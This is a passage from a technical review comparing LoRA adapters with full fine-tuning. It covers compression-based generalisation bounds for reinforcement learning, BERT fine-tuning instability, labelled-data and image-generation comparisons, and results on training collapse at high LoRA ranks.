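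- ln(2/δ) is the price of confidence. At 95% it is 3.7, which is negligible next to a description of several thousand bits.
- 1/√n covers luck in the sampled answers.
- Dividing by 2m makes the penalty shrink as the number of prompts grows.

The term C ln 2 arises because the proof divides a total failure probability of δ among all possible updates. Each update gets a share proportional to 2⁻ᶜ, so every extra bit of description halves the share. The shares add up to no more than δ, so the guarantee holds for all updates at once, including the one training selects. A smaller share requires a wider margin, and by Hoeffding's inequality the margin grows with the square root of C.

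Random token choice complicates this proof because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the probabilities of its answers change with the weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang solve this by separating the randomness from the model. At each step, they add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score and choose the token with the highest total. A known theorem shows that this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling.

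For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Their log-probabilities are −0.36 and −1.20. If the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.5, the totals are −0.26 and 0.30, so the model writes the second token. Over many draws, it writes the second token 30% of the time. Because the random numbers do not depend on the weights, the proof can treat them as part of the question. Each model then gives one answer to each combination of question and random numbers, and the usual reasoning about test scores applies.

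This separates two sources of error. The error from sampling the training prompts shrinks as 1/√m, and the error from sampling the model's answers shrinks as 1/√(mn). With 64 answers per prompt, the factor 1 + 1/√n is 1.125. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 1, so a much tighter guarantee requires more prompts or a shorter description.

### How many bits the guarantee allows

The mathematics dataset in the study had 456,285 prompts. With 64 answers per prompt and 95% confidence, the penalty depends on the size of the update as follows.

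| Update | Description length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A highly compressed adapter | 6,000 bits | 7.6 points |
| 3 million adapter parameters at 2.3 bits each | 6.9 million bits | 258 points |
| 4 billion weights at 2.3 bits each | 9.2 billion bits | 9,400 points |

The bound becomes vacuous at about one million bits. On a large model, both full fine-tuning and an ordinary rank-1 LoRA exceed that limit unless their updates compress extremely well, so the bound does not otherwise distinguish standard adapters from full fine-tuning.

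With a smaller dataset, the update needs a much shorter description to keep the same penalty. For a penalty of 10 points, the description can use about 10,400 bits with 456,285 prompts, about 207 bits with 10,000 prompts and 2 bits with 500. The formula is therefore least helpful for the smallest datasets, where overfitting is the greatest concern.

### Compressing the trained model

To get a short description without losing too much accuracy, Zhu, Alur and Kang trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba, in three stages.

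1. They trained a teacher with a rank-64 LoRA on correctness rewards for 200 steps.
2. They trained a student by on-policy distillation, with feedback from the teacher on every token. The student used TinyLoRA, with only 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total.
3. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels and compressed the result.

Five levels require about 2.3 bits per number, but the compression uses fewer bits for the more common levels. In the programming adapter, more than 80% of the numbers fell on a single level near zero, so its description was less than half as long as the mathematics adapter's, even though the two have the same number of parameters.

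The researchers repeated this for four kinds of task. The last column below follows from their formula. It includes a further 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of the whole dataset.

| Task | Prompts | Description length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
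| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

Text-to-SQL has the longest description but the smallest penalty, because it has over five times as many prompts as any other task.

Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'. A separate calculation for Text-to-SQL uses the three-level reward from training, which has a wider range than a right-or-wrong mark and so a larger penalty. It gives a guarantee of 56%, compared with 4% for the untrained model and 64% for the student.

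The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered. Training TinyLoRA directly on correctness rewards, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with a standard rank-1 LoRA made the bound vacuous however coarsely they rounded the parameters. Kang's newsletter post *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* explains that standard LoRA needs at least one parameter for each input and output dimension of every layer it adapts, which is still too many. A rank-1 LoRA on a smaller, two-billion-parameter model gave guarantees only slightly better than random guessing and worse than that model's accuracy before training.

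These guarantees are weaker evidence against memorisation than they appear. Each stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the final mathematics teacher and student together trained on at most 25,600 prompts, or 5.6% of the dataset. Neither had trained on most of the prompts used to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy is therefore close to an ordinary held-out score, and it would be close to the true accuracy even if the student had memorised every prompt it trained on.

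Zhu, Alur and Kang prove a simpler bound, which does not depend on description length, for a model tested on prompts held out from training. With 4,096 held-out prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 2.4 points for any model, including one with every weight changed. A developer who can set aside that many prompts gets a tighter guarantee from an ordinary test than from the compression bound. The compression bound is useful when every prompt is needed for training.

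The researchers used the simpler bound to test each student on the three tasks it had not trained on. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's. The worst result was for the Text-to-SQL student on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the untrained model's. The penalty could account for over half of that shortfall.

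The compression bound also requires the pretrained model to be independent of the training prompts, which is hard to check. The mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026. If Alibaba's pretraining data included some of those problems, the guarantee would not strictly apply.

### Vacuous bounds and actual overfitting

The bound gives an upper limit on overfitting, so a very high limit is not evidence that overfitting occurs. A penalty of 9,400 points for full fine-tuning is compatible with a real gap of 50 points, 5 points or none. In benign overfitting, for instance, the model stores label noise, which loosens an information bound but does little harm to predictions.

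Even among adapters, measured gaps often do not follow the bounds. Cadenhead and colleagues derived bounds for several LoRA variants from the formula of Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues. For square matrices, the bound for Cheap LoRA is smaller than LoRA's by a factor of √2, but Cheap LoRA had the larger measured gap on paraphrases. The bound also grows by a factor of √k when a developer trains k adapters in sequence, yet two variants that differed in this way had similar measured gaps.

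Cadenhead and colleagues also point out that a bound on the update alone does not cover the whole fine-tuned model. Their bound for the whole model adds a correction that depends on the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the update. A rank limit does not restrict those values, so an adapter with few parameters can still have a large correction.

### Search and description

The compression bound depends on how many bits it takes to encode the final update, not on the search that found it. Zhu, Alur and Kang use this by letting a teacher with millions of parameters explore freely, then counting only the student's few thousand bits. The student's guarantee would hold even if the teacher had memorised some of its training problems, but there is no useful guarantee for the teacher itself.

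This weakens the link between the bound and premise 4, that the model should be restricted during training. A developer could in principle change every weight, compress the result to 6,000 bits and get the same 7.6-point penalty as someone who trained a tiny adapter from the start. The study does not show whether a fully fine-tuned model would still be accurate after such compression, because its teachers were LoRA adapters.

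The students that learned from a teacher reached higher accuracy than equally small adapters trained directly on rewards alone, which suggests that restricting the update during training can lower accuracy. But the teacher replaced one reward per answer with feedback on every token, so the improvement could come from the larger search, the denser feedback or both. Training a teacher by full fine-tuning and distilling it in the same way would show whether more freedom in the search helps or harms the compressed model.

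## Comparisons on small labelled datasets

The most direct way to test whether adapters overfit less than full fine-tuning is to train both on the same small dataset and score them on new examples. If full fine-tuning scores lower, overfitting is only one possible cause. The model may have failed to learn even the training examples, or the researchers may have given it a worse learning rate. Both problems have affected published comparisons.

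### Failed BERT runs

The larger version of BERT gave erratic results when fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. The random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the new output layer, could determine whether the classifier was good or useless. Researchers usually blamed the small datasets, or catastrophic forgetting of what BERT had learned in pretraining. He, Liu and colleagues (2021) cited two studies of this instability when they wrote, in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, that full fine-tuning can overfit.

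Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found a different problem in the failed runs when they examined the training loss. They used RTE, a dataset of 2,491 sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. In the failed runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving two labels equal probability. These models had not learned the training examples, so they could not have overfitted them. The gradients in BERT's lower layers had become so small that training barely changed those layers.

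Part of the cause was that the code released with BERT left out a correction from the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero and are too small early in training, so the standard algorithm corrects them. Without the correction, and with the usual settings, the first step is 3.2 times too large, the tenth 6.5 times and the hundredth 3.2 times. The error fades after about 1,000 steps, but training on a small dataset often ends before then. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, trained BERT on RTE with 50 seeds and found that without the correction, 48% of the runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring it greatly reduced the variation between seeds.

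The other cause was that training stopped too soon. Three passes over 1,000 examples, in batches of 32, take about 94 steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer on 1,000 examples of MNLI, a similar task with three possible labels, average test accuracy rose from 52.2% to 67.5%. If full fine-tuning had been using its extra freedom to fit quirks of the training set, more steps on the same examples should have lowered test accuracy. Resetting BERT's top layers to random values before training also raised accuracy after three passes, from 52.2% to 66.4%. This reset moves the model away from its pretrained weights, whereas an adapter is supposed to help by keeping the model close to them.

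Mosbach and colleagues extended the same test by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and training for as many steps as they would have on the full datasets. For the largest, with 104,744 examples, that meant going over the same 1,000 examples about 314 times. Only one run failed across the three datasets. The models still scored lower than those trained on all the data, as one would expect with fewer examples.

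Their final recipe, which used the corrected optimiser and twenty passes, raised average accuracy on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3%. Always giving the more common answer would score 53%. Fixing the optimiser therefore helped more than Mixout, a method that encourages the weights to stay near their pretrained values, which reached 65.3% and varied almost three times as much between seeds.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that overfitting is not an issue, because accuracy on new examples didn't fall even when the training loss reached 0.00001. But the models did overfit in the textbook sense, since they had a large generalisation gap. With almost no training loss, they would have got nearly every training example right, yet they were right on about two-thirds of new ones. Full fine-tuning on small datasets therefore memorised the training set, with no visible harm to accuracy on new examples. The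 experiment doesn't test whether an adapter would have had a smaller gap.

### Early comparisons with adapters

He et al. compared full fine-tuning with an older kind of adapter than LoRA, a small network inserted after parts of each layer. It reduces the layer's output to fewer numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original. They trained RoBERTa-base on four specialised classification tasks, with five seeds each.

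| Task | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 515 | 88.9 | 90.4 |
| Purpose of citations | 1,688 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Relations in scientific text | 3,219 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| Chemical–protein interactions | 4,169 | 81.7 | 82.9 |

The adapter led on all four small datasets, by 1.9 points on average. On four tasks with 20,000 to 180,000 examples, the two methods scored about the same. He and colleagues attribute the adapter's lead to overfitting by full fine-tuning, as premises 2 and 3 would suggest. The test scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with the optimisation problems found in BERT.

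Unequal tuning also widened the adapter's lead in a second experiment, which used 1,000 examples from each of eight standard tasks. On BERT, the adapter averaged 72.4% and full fine-tuning 69.9%. But the researchers chose the best of three adapter sizes for each task, while full fine-tuning used one setting throughout. With a single size, the adapter averaged 71.2%, so about half of its lead came from choosing the size for each task. On RoBERTa, using a single size reduced the lead from 0.7 points to 0.3.

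A second unfairness was that several studies used the same examples to decide when to stop training and to calculate the final score, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*. To measure the effect, they split the RTE validation set in half. Choosing the model and scoring it on the same half, instead of on separate halves, raised LoRA's accuracy from 75.1% to 77.7% and that of prefix tuning, another restricted method, from 57.8% to 67.2%. Full fine-tuning rose only from 79.3% to 79.6%. Reusing the examples therefore made restricted methods look better relative to full fine-tuning.

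Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on twelve tasks, using 10 to 20 seeds per task and separate sets for early stopping and scoring. All the models started from RoBERTa-base.

| Training examples | Tasks | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 3 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| More than 10,000 | 4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |

Earlier claims that adapters match full fine-tuning did not hold on the larger tasks, but the first row is the best evidence for adapters. Among the three smallest tasks, LoRA led by 12 points on CB and by nearly as much on COPA, and with 20 seeds neither lead is likely to be due to chance. On the third, WSC, both methods scored exactly 63.46% in every run, which suggests that all the models predicted the same label for every question.

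In COPA, a model chooses which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, so guessing would score about 50%. Full fine-tuning scored 54.7%. The model may have overfit the few hundred training examples or never learned them, and telling which requires training accuracy as well as test scores. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of trainable parameters within each restricted method. Using fewer parameters tended to make results more stable across seeds, but did not consistently make them better or worse. If a large parameter count were itself causing overfitting, the smaller versions should also have scored higher.

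### Five thousand written examples

Recent studies use far larger models and search the learning rate more carefully. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports results for nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on four datasets of 5,000 examples each. The authors work for Baseten, which sells model training and serving, and the datasets come from its customers. The tasks include answering support requests and reviewing security findings, and the targets are written answers rather than labels.

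Each model was trained for one pass over the data, with five candidate learning rates for rank-64 LoRA and four for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning's best validation loss was equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 comparisons, each of which used the same data and batch size for both methods. Choosing the best run by the same loss that is reported makes both methods look better than they are. This bias slightly favours LoRA, which had more learning rates to choose from, so it doesn't explain the result.

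LoRA performed almost as well as full fine-tuning, recovering a median of 98% of its improvement over the pretrained model. At the default settings, LoRA's loss was on average 0.008 nats per token higher than full fine-tuning's in the smallest model and 0.003 higher in the largest. A gap of 0.003 nats means that LoRA gave the correct token a probability about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, on average. Reducing the rank to 8 raised the loss slightly, by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, so a tighter restriction didn't help in a single training pass.

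One pass gives a model little opportunity to memorise, so O'Neill and colleagues also trained two eight-billion-parameter models for 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes. With both methods and on all four tasks, validation loss reached its minimum at about two passes and then rose steadily, and by the eighth pass it was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks. By this measure the models overfitted, and LoRA did not prevent it. Qwen3-1.7B, with about a fifth as many parameters, overfitted more than the larger models. This is the opposite of what a simple count of free parameters would predict, but the smaller model had also learned less in pretraining, so parameter count may not be the reason.

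In further LoRA runs, fresh examples worked better than repeated ones. For the same number of training steps, using 10,000 examples instead of making repeated passes over 5,000 lowered the loss in all twelve comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with 15,000 examples, four passes were worse than one or two.

As the loss rose, the scores for the model's answers held steady or improved up to the eighth pass. A language model graded the answers against criteria agreed with each customer. The loss may have risen because repeated training makes a model overconfident. If the correct token is a model's second choice and its probability falls from 10% to 1%, the loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats, but the model's first choice, and so its written answer, may stay the same. The grades are weaker evidence because O'Neill and colleagues had refined the training examples until they passed the same grader.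 On these grades, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, with a clear lead on one task, about property leasing.

Both methods also hurt performance outside the training task. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a length limit. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on it before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two passes of full fine-tuning on the support task, and 0.34 after eight. LoRA caused similar losses, unlike in the programming experiments of Biderman and colleagues, where it lost much less performance than full fine-tuning. The losses were largest on tasks that rely heavily on instructions, and extra passes caused almost no loss on some tasks.

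These datasets are small, but the supervision isn't sparse, since every token of a written answer is a training target. The results show that an adapter can overfit a small text dataset about as much as full fine-tuning does, but they don't cover the case where each example has only a label.

### One label per example

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA for classifying chatbot requests as safe or unsafe. The training set had 29,095 requests with one label each, which gives at most 29,095 bits of supervision. Full fine-tuning changed 396 million parameters and LoRA changed about 8 million. At 2 bits per parameter, even LoRA could store over 500 times as much information as the labels contain, so with either method the labels left most of the weights undetermined.

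The researchers used two models with the same size and pretraining data, an encoder, which reads the whole request at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right. They set the learning rates in advance, following an earlier finding that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. They also said beforehand that they would treat a difference within two points as equivalence. Most conditions had 15 seeds. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on safe requests and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

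| Model and training target | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | Preset | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Decoder, label from a new output layer | Preset | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Decoder, label written as a word | Preset | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, label followed by a reason | Preset | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| Encoder, label | Searched | 84.4% | 84.1% |

At the preset learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than adapters whenever the models learned from labels alone, contrary to the argument for adapters. The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, from one-eighth to five times the preset rate, and used separate validation data to choose among them.

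LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. Its validation score was 83.6% at the preset rate, 86.3% to 86.9% at lower rates and 68.0% at the highest. Full fine-tuning scored between 85.9% and 86.8% at rates up to its preset one and fell only to 83.2% at the highest. For both methods, the best rate was a quarter of the preset one. When Alderete and colleagues repeated the main test with the rates found by the search, LoRA led by 0.4 points, well within the margin of equivalence. Full fine-tuning's original lead came almost entirely from LoRA's preset learning rate.

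The preset rate was probably too high because the researchers multiplied the adapter's output by 16, whereas O'Neill and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.5. The best LoRA learning rates in the two studies were 0.00005 and 0.001, a twentyfold difference, but multiplying each rate by its study's scaling factor gives 0.0008 and 0.0005, which are fairly close. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences in rank and in the models, but it shows why a rate borrowed from one LoRA study can be badly wrong in another. A comparison can therefore favour either method if researchers tune only one of them.

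Alderete and colleagues did not repeat the search in the decoder comparisons, but they found that halving LoRA's rate raised the score of the decoder that writes its label as a word by 1.67 points, more than half of its 2.65-point deficit. Further tuning might close the remaining gap of about one point, but it might also improve full fine-tuning.

Making the supervision denser helped LoRA more than full fine-tuning. In one version, the decoder learned to write the label and then a one-sentence reason, which raised the average target length from 2 tokens to 37. At test time the label still came first, so the reason could not influence it. LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning 1.3, which closed the gap. Adding the same fixed sentence after every label gave no gain, so the length of the target was not the cause. Reasons taken from other requests with the same label gave 60% of the original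 gain.

If the argument for adapters is right, their advantage should be greatest when supervision is sparsest. Here, LoRA did worst relative to full fine-tuning when it was trained on the label alone. The size of this effect is uncertain because all the decoder runs with reasons used a LoRA rate that was probably too high, but the result does not support the prediction.

### Requests unlike the training data

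Under either method, high accuracy on the test set did not carry over to requests from other sources. Alderete and colleagues compared their models with Ministral 3 8B, a general language model about twenty times larger, which they prompted to classify each request but did not train. The trained models below used a new output layer and the preset learning rates.

| Model | Disguised attacks and similar harmless requests (accuracy) | Real chat requests (accuracy) | Harmless requests flagged as unsafe |
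|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, LoRA | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Prompted 8B model | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

The harmless requests in the last column contain words that make them look dangerous. On ordinary test data, every trained model scored above the 8B model's 76.8%, so the trained models had learned features that work mainly on requests like those in the training set. The classification threshold was not the only problem, because the trained models in the table were also worse than the 8B model at ranking unsafe requests above safe ones on all three sources.

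Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA in every column, but this isn't evidence against LoRA, because LoRA's learning rate was too high in these runs. Overfitting alone can't explain the gap to the prompted 8B model either, since that model is larger and may have seen some of the requests in pretraining. The table does show that limiting the rank was not enough to make a classifier robust. The difference between the two methods is much smaller than the gap between either one and the prompted model in the last column.

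### Tens to hundreds of examples

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) contains the smallest direct comparison with a recent language model. The model is given three pairs of grids, each showing a pattern before and after a transformation, and has to write a short program that performs the transformation. Ma and Anand fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 programs with one operation and 100 that combine two. Before training, the model could not do the task at all.

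After training on these 550 examples, the model solved an average of 18.3% of new two-operation tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With 250 two-operation examples instead of 100, it solved 33.6%. Its successes covered 139 different pairs of operations, more than memorised answers would explain. Full fine-tuning of eight billion parameters therefore generalised modestly from a few hundred examples.

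In a repeat of the 100-example condition, rank-32 LoRA gave a result within the range of the fully fine-tuned models. Those models varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3 points even after Ma and Anand excluded one of the seven seeds as a training failure, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between the methods.

The choice of examples had a far larger effect than any difference between full fine-tuning and adapters that this comparison could have missed. In one version, every two-operation program could be replaced by a single operation, as when two mirror reflections amount to a half-turn. Models trained on these programs solved at most about 1% of the new tasks. They received just as much feedback, but it also fitted a simpler rule, and they didn't learn to combine operations. A low-rank restriction doesn't prevent models from learning the simpler rule, because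 that rule doesn't require a higher rank.

Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems when reliable judgements are expensive, has tested even fewer labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between trusted labels and labels from a weak model that cost a tenth as much. With a budget worth 65 trusted labels, buying about 650 weak labels and no trusted ones worked best, giving an average accuracy of 70% across three yes-or-no tasks. With a budget worth 4,097 trusted labels, buying only trusted labels gave 87%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 70% to 75%, so some of the shortfall came from the model not recognising the task rather than from overfitting.

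Larger models needed fewer labels. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 256 trusted examples brought out most of what Llama-3-70B knew, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the 8B version. Mallen and Belrose regard this as weak evidence, but it suggests that the number of labels a model needs depends more on what it already knows than on how many weights it has. They fine-tuned these models with LoRA and, in most experiments, used validation data to decide when to stop early. Their results show how well an adapter can learn from few labels, but not whether full fine-tuning does worse, because they did not compare the two.

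In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used at most 650 examples to train reward models, which judge which of two answers better follows an instruction. When the training and test questions were of the same kind, LoRA was the best of seven methods on 81% of the datasets. When the test questions differed, methods that work with the model's internal representations did better than LoRA, but they were still close to guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest changes between training and test questions. For example, some models failed when a question offered the assistant $100 for a wrong answer. The researchers argue that the models had learned to favour answers typical of internet text rather than answers that follow instructions. Like the study of trusted labels, this is evidence about the limits of LoRA, and it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would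 have learned the intended rule more or less often.

### Adapters that overfit a single image

Image generation provides the clearest case of an adapter overfitting. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. Users can teach it a particular object, such as their own dog, by fine-tuning it on photographs. *T-LoRA* (Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues, 2025) did this for 25 objects, using one photograph of each. The adapted model tended to reproduce the photograph's pose and background even when the prompt asked for a different scene.

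The researchers measured how closely the generated object matched the photograph, with the background removed, and how closely the whole picture matched the prompt. Higher is better on both scores.

| Method | Match to the object | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.890 | 0.250 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.900 | 0.243 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.901 | 0.232 |
| T-LoRA, rank 64 | 0.900 | 0.256 |
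| SVDiff | 0.753 | 0.295 |

As the rank rose from 4 to 64, plain LoRA's outputs followed the prompt less closely and matched the object only slightly better. This supports the first half of premise 4, since the tighter restriction at lower ranks left less room for learning accidental details.

Besides the rank, the stage of the process at which the adapter was trained also mattered. When Soboleva and colleagues trained LoRA on different stages separately, the early stages, where the picture is still mostly noise, caused rapid memorisation of poses and backgrounds, because the model settles the overall layout there. When these stages were left out of training, the model got the object's shape wrong. T-LoRA instead lowers the rank to about half its maximum at the noisiest stages and raises it as the picture becomes clearer. At rank 64, this change alone improved the match to the prompt from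 0.232 to 0.240. Also starting the adapter's directions at right angles to each other, so that they carry separate information, raised it to 0.256.

T-LoRA with a maximum rank of 64 scores higher on both measures than plain LoRA does at rank 4, despite the higher rank. SVDiff restricts updates much more than either, adjusting only the strengths of the directions already in each weight matrix. It follows the prompt best but often fails to reproduce the object, so it avoids memorising the photograph partly by learning too little from it.

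## Comparisons in reinforcement learning with correctness rewards

If sparse supervision makes full fine-tuning overfit, its disadvantage relative to adapters should be largest with correctness rewards, the sparsest supervision in common use. Several research groups and independent developers have trained models with both methods on the same problems. When they tuned both, they mostly found little difference in final accuracy. In most of the large failures they report, the model stopped receiving rewards on its training problems or never received any.

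### Equal peaks at rank 1

For its main reinforcement learning experiments, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The lab chose Llama over Alibaba's Qwen models because Qwen's pretraining data include material that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The lab tried a range of learning rates for full fine-tuning and for each LoRA rank, then compared the best runs.

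LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, as far as the lab could tell given the noise in reinforcement learning. Its best learning rate was about ten times higher, and it performed well over a wider range of rates.

The lab also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of about 103,000 problems, and let the model write answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Full fine-tuning and LoRA at various ranks improved almost identically at the best learning rate for each setting. They also scored similarly on held-out problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students. Under both methods, the model's answers grew longer as it learned to backtrack and check its work.

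The lab had expected this result based on its count of reward bits. The experiments are good evidence that a rank-1 adapter can learn as much from correctness rewards as full fine-tuning. They don't show that full fine-tuning overfits, since overfitting should have made it score below the adapters on AIME.

LoRA works across a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning, so a developer who tries only one rate is more likely to get a poor result from full fine-tuning. The developer might mistake that result for overfitting, but the difference in range isn't evidence of it, since a badly chosen rate can simply make training unstable.

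### Replications and a test with 500 problems

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, used the smallest training set of these comparisons. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems with a variant of GRPO, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at five ranks from 1 to 256. They tuned the learning rate for each setup and recorded the reward on the training problems and on 50 held-out ones. The best rewards were similar across LoRA ranks on both sets.

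At a learning rate of about 0.000004, training and test rewards rose steadily under both full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA. At four times that rate, both rewards fell to nearly zero under both methods. When asked a simple question about someone's age, the fully fine-tuned model eventually repeated the word "total" over and over. Since training and test rewards fell together, this was a training collapse rather than overfitting, and restricting the rank to 256 didn't prevent it.

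Chen, Villar and Hayou also found that LoRA doesn't always need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. When they initialized B randomly and A to zero, and added BA without rescaling it, the best rate was roughly the same for full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank. The usual tenfold difference therefore depends on how developers set up LoRA, not on the rank limit alone. But their held-out test is small and they used a single seed, so they could have missed a difference of several points between methods.

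Two replications support parity between rank-1 LoRA and full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, reports that the two matched in a learning-rate search on Qwen3-1.7B with 7,500 MATH problems. Each run lasted only 50 steps of 32 questions, so it covered at most 1,600 questions, about a fifth of the training set. Hugging Face's documentation for its TRL training library reports a 500-step comparison on SmolLM3-3B. Rank-1 LoRA and full fine-tuning had matching training rewards when LoRA's learning rate was ten times higher, but the comparison has no held-out score.

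LoRA matched full fine-tuning less closely in experiments by the developer kalomaze, in *RL Learning with LoRA*. When a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had to keep a growing list of names in alphabetical order, full fine-tuning earned slightly more reward than LoRA. On a harder task, restoring shuffled sentences to their original order, ranks 1 and 4 were well behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps. The differences between ranks were even larger for a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

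The lower ranks may have learned more slowly because their updates were smaller. kalomaze multiplied the adapter's output by 64/√r instead of the usual α/r. In Chen, Villar and Hayou's theory, the change in a layer's output at each step is proportional to this multiplier times the rank. Here that product grows as √r, so at the same learning rate, each step at rank 64 would be about eight times as large as at rank 1. kalomaze points out that the reward at rank 1 didn't seem to have levelled off, so longer training might have closed the gap. All of these results are training rewards, which can't show whether any of the models overfitted.

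### Accuracy near zero at rank 128

Kazakov and Javat report a result that conflicts with the lab's. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, but only on DeepMath-Hard, the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. Each run made one pass over the data, with eight answers per question and 64 answers per step. They kept the learning rate at 0.00001 instead of tuning it for each method, and used the same LoRA scaling as Thinking Machines Lab, with α = 32. The table also includes their two structured adapters, DoRA and QuanTA.

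| Trainable part | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 87 million | 77.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 45 million | 84.0% |
| QuanTA | 35 million | 84.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion | 77.3% |

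These figures come from one random seed. Over three seeds, the averages were 73.2% for full fine-tuning, 74.4% for DoRA and 75.1% for QuanTA, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points. The structured adapters' seven-point lead in the table therefore isn't reliable, and neither is the decline from 79.3% at rank 1 to 73.1% at rank 64. But the failure at high rank is much too large to be noise, and a second seed at rank 256 also ended near zero.

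Kazakov and Javat then tested whether larger batches would help by making the updates less noisy.

| Trainable part | 64 answers per step | 128 answers per step | 256 answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

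Quadrupling the batch size made most results worse, and rank 64 now failed as well. Some of the decline comes from shorter training, because each run still made only one pass over the data and so took 168 steps instead of 674. Rank 256 still failed when 16 answers were sampled per question instead of eight, reaching 6.6% while full fine-tuning scored 79.1%.

At 64 answers per step, training with a constant learning rate collapsed under every method. In one QuanTA run on MATH, the reward peaked near step 200 and had fallen almost to zero by step 280. Kazakov and Javat prevented the collapse by raising the rate gradually at the start and then lowering it over the rest of the run. Thinking Machines Lab had used a constant rate without such a collapse.

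### A failure to learn

In the runs with 256 answers per step, LoRA at ranks 64, 128 and 256 got almost no training problems right throughout training, while rank 8 improved steadily. The high-rank adapters therefore failed to learn rather than overfitting.

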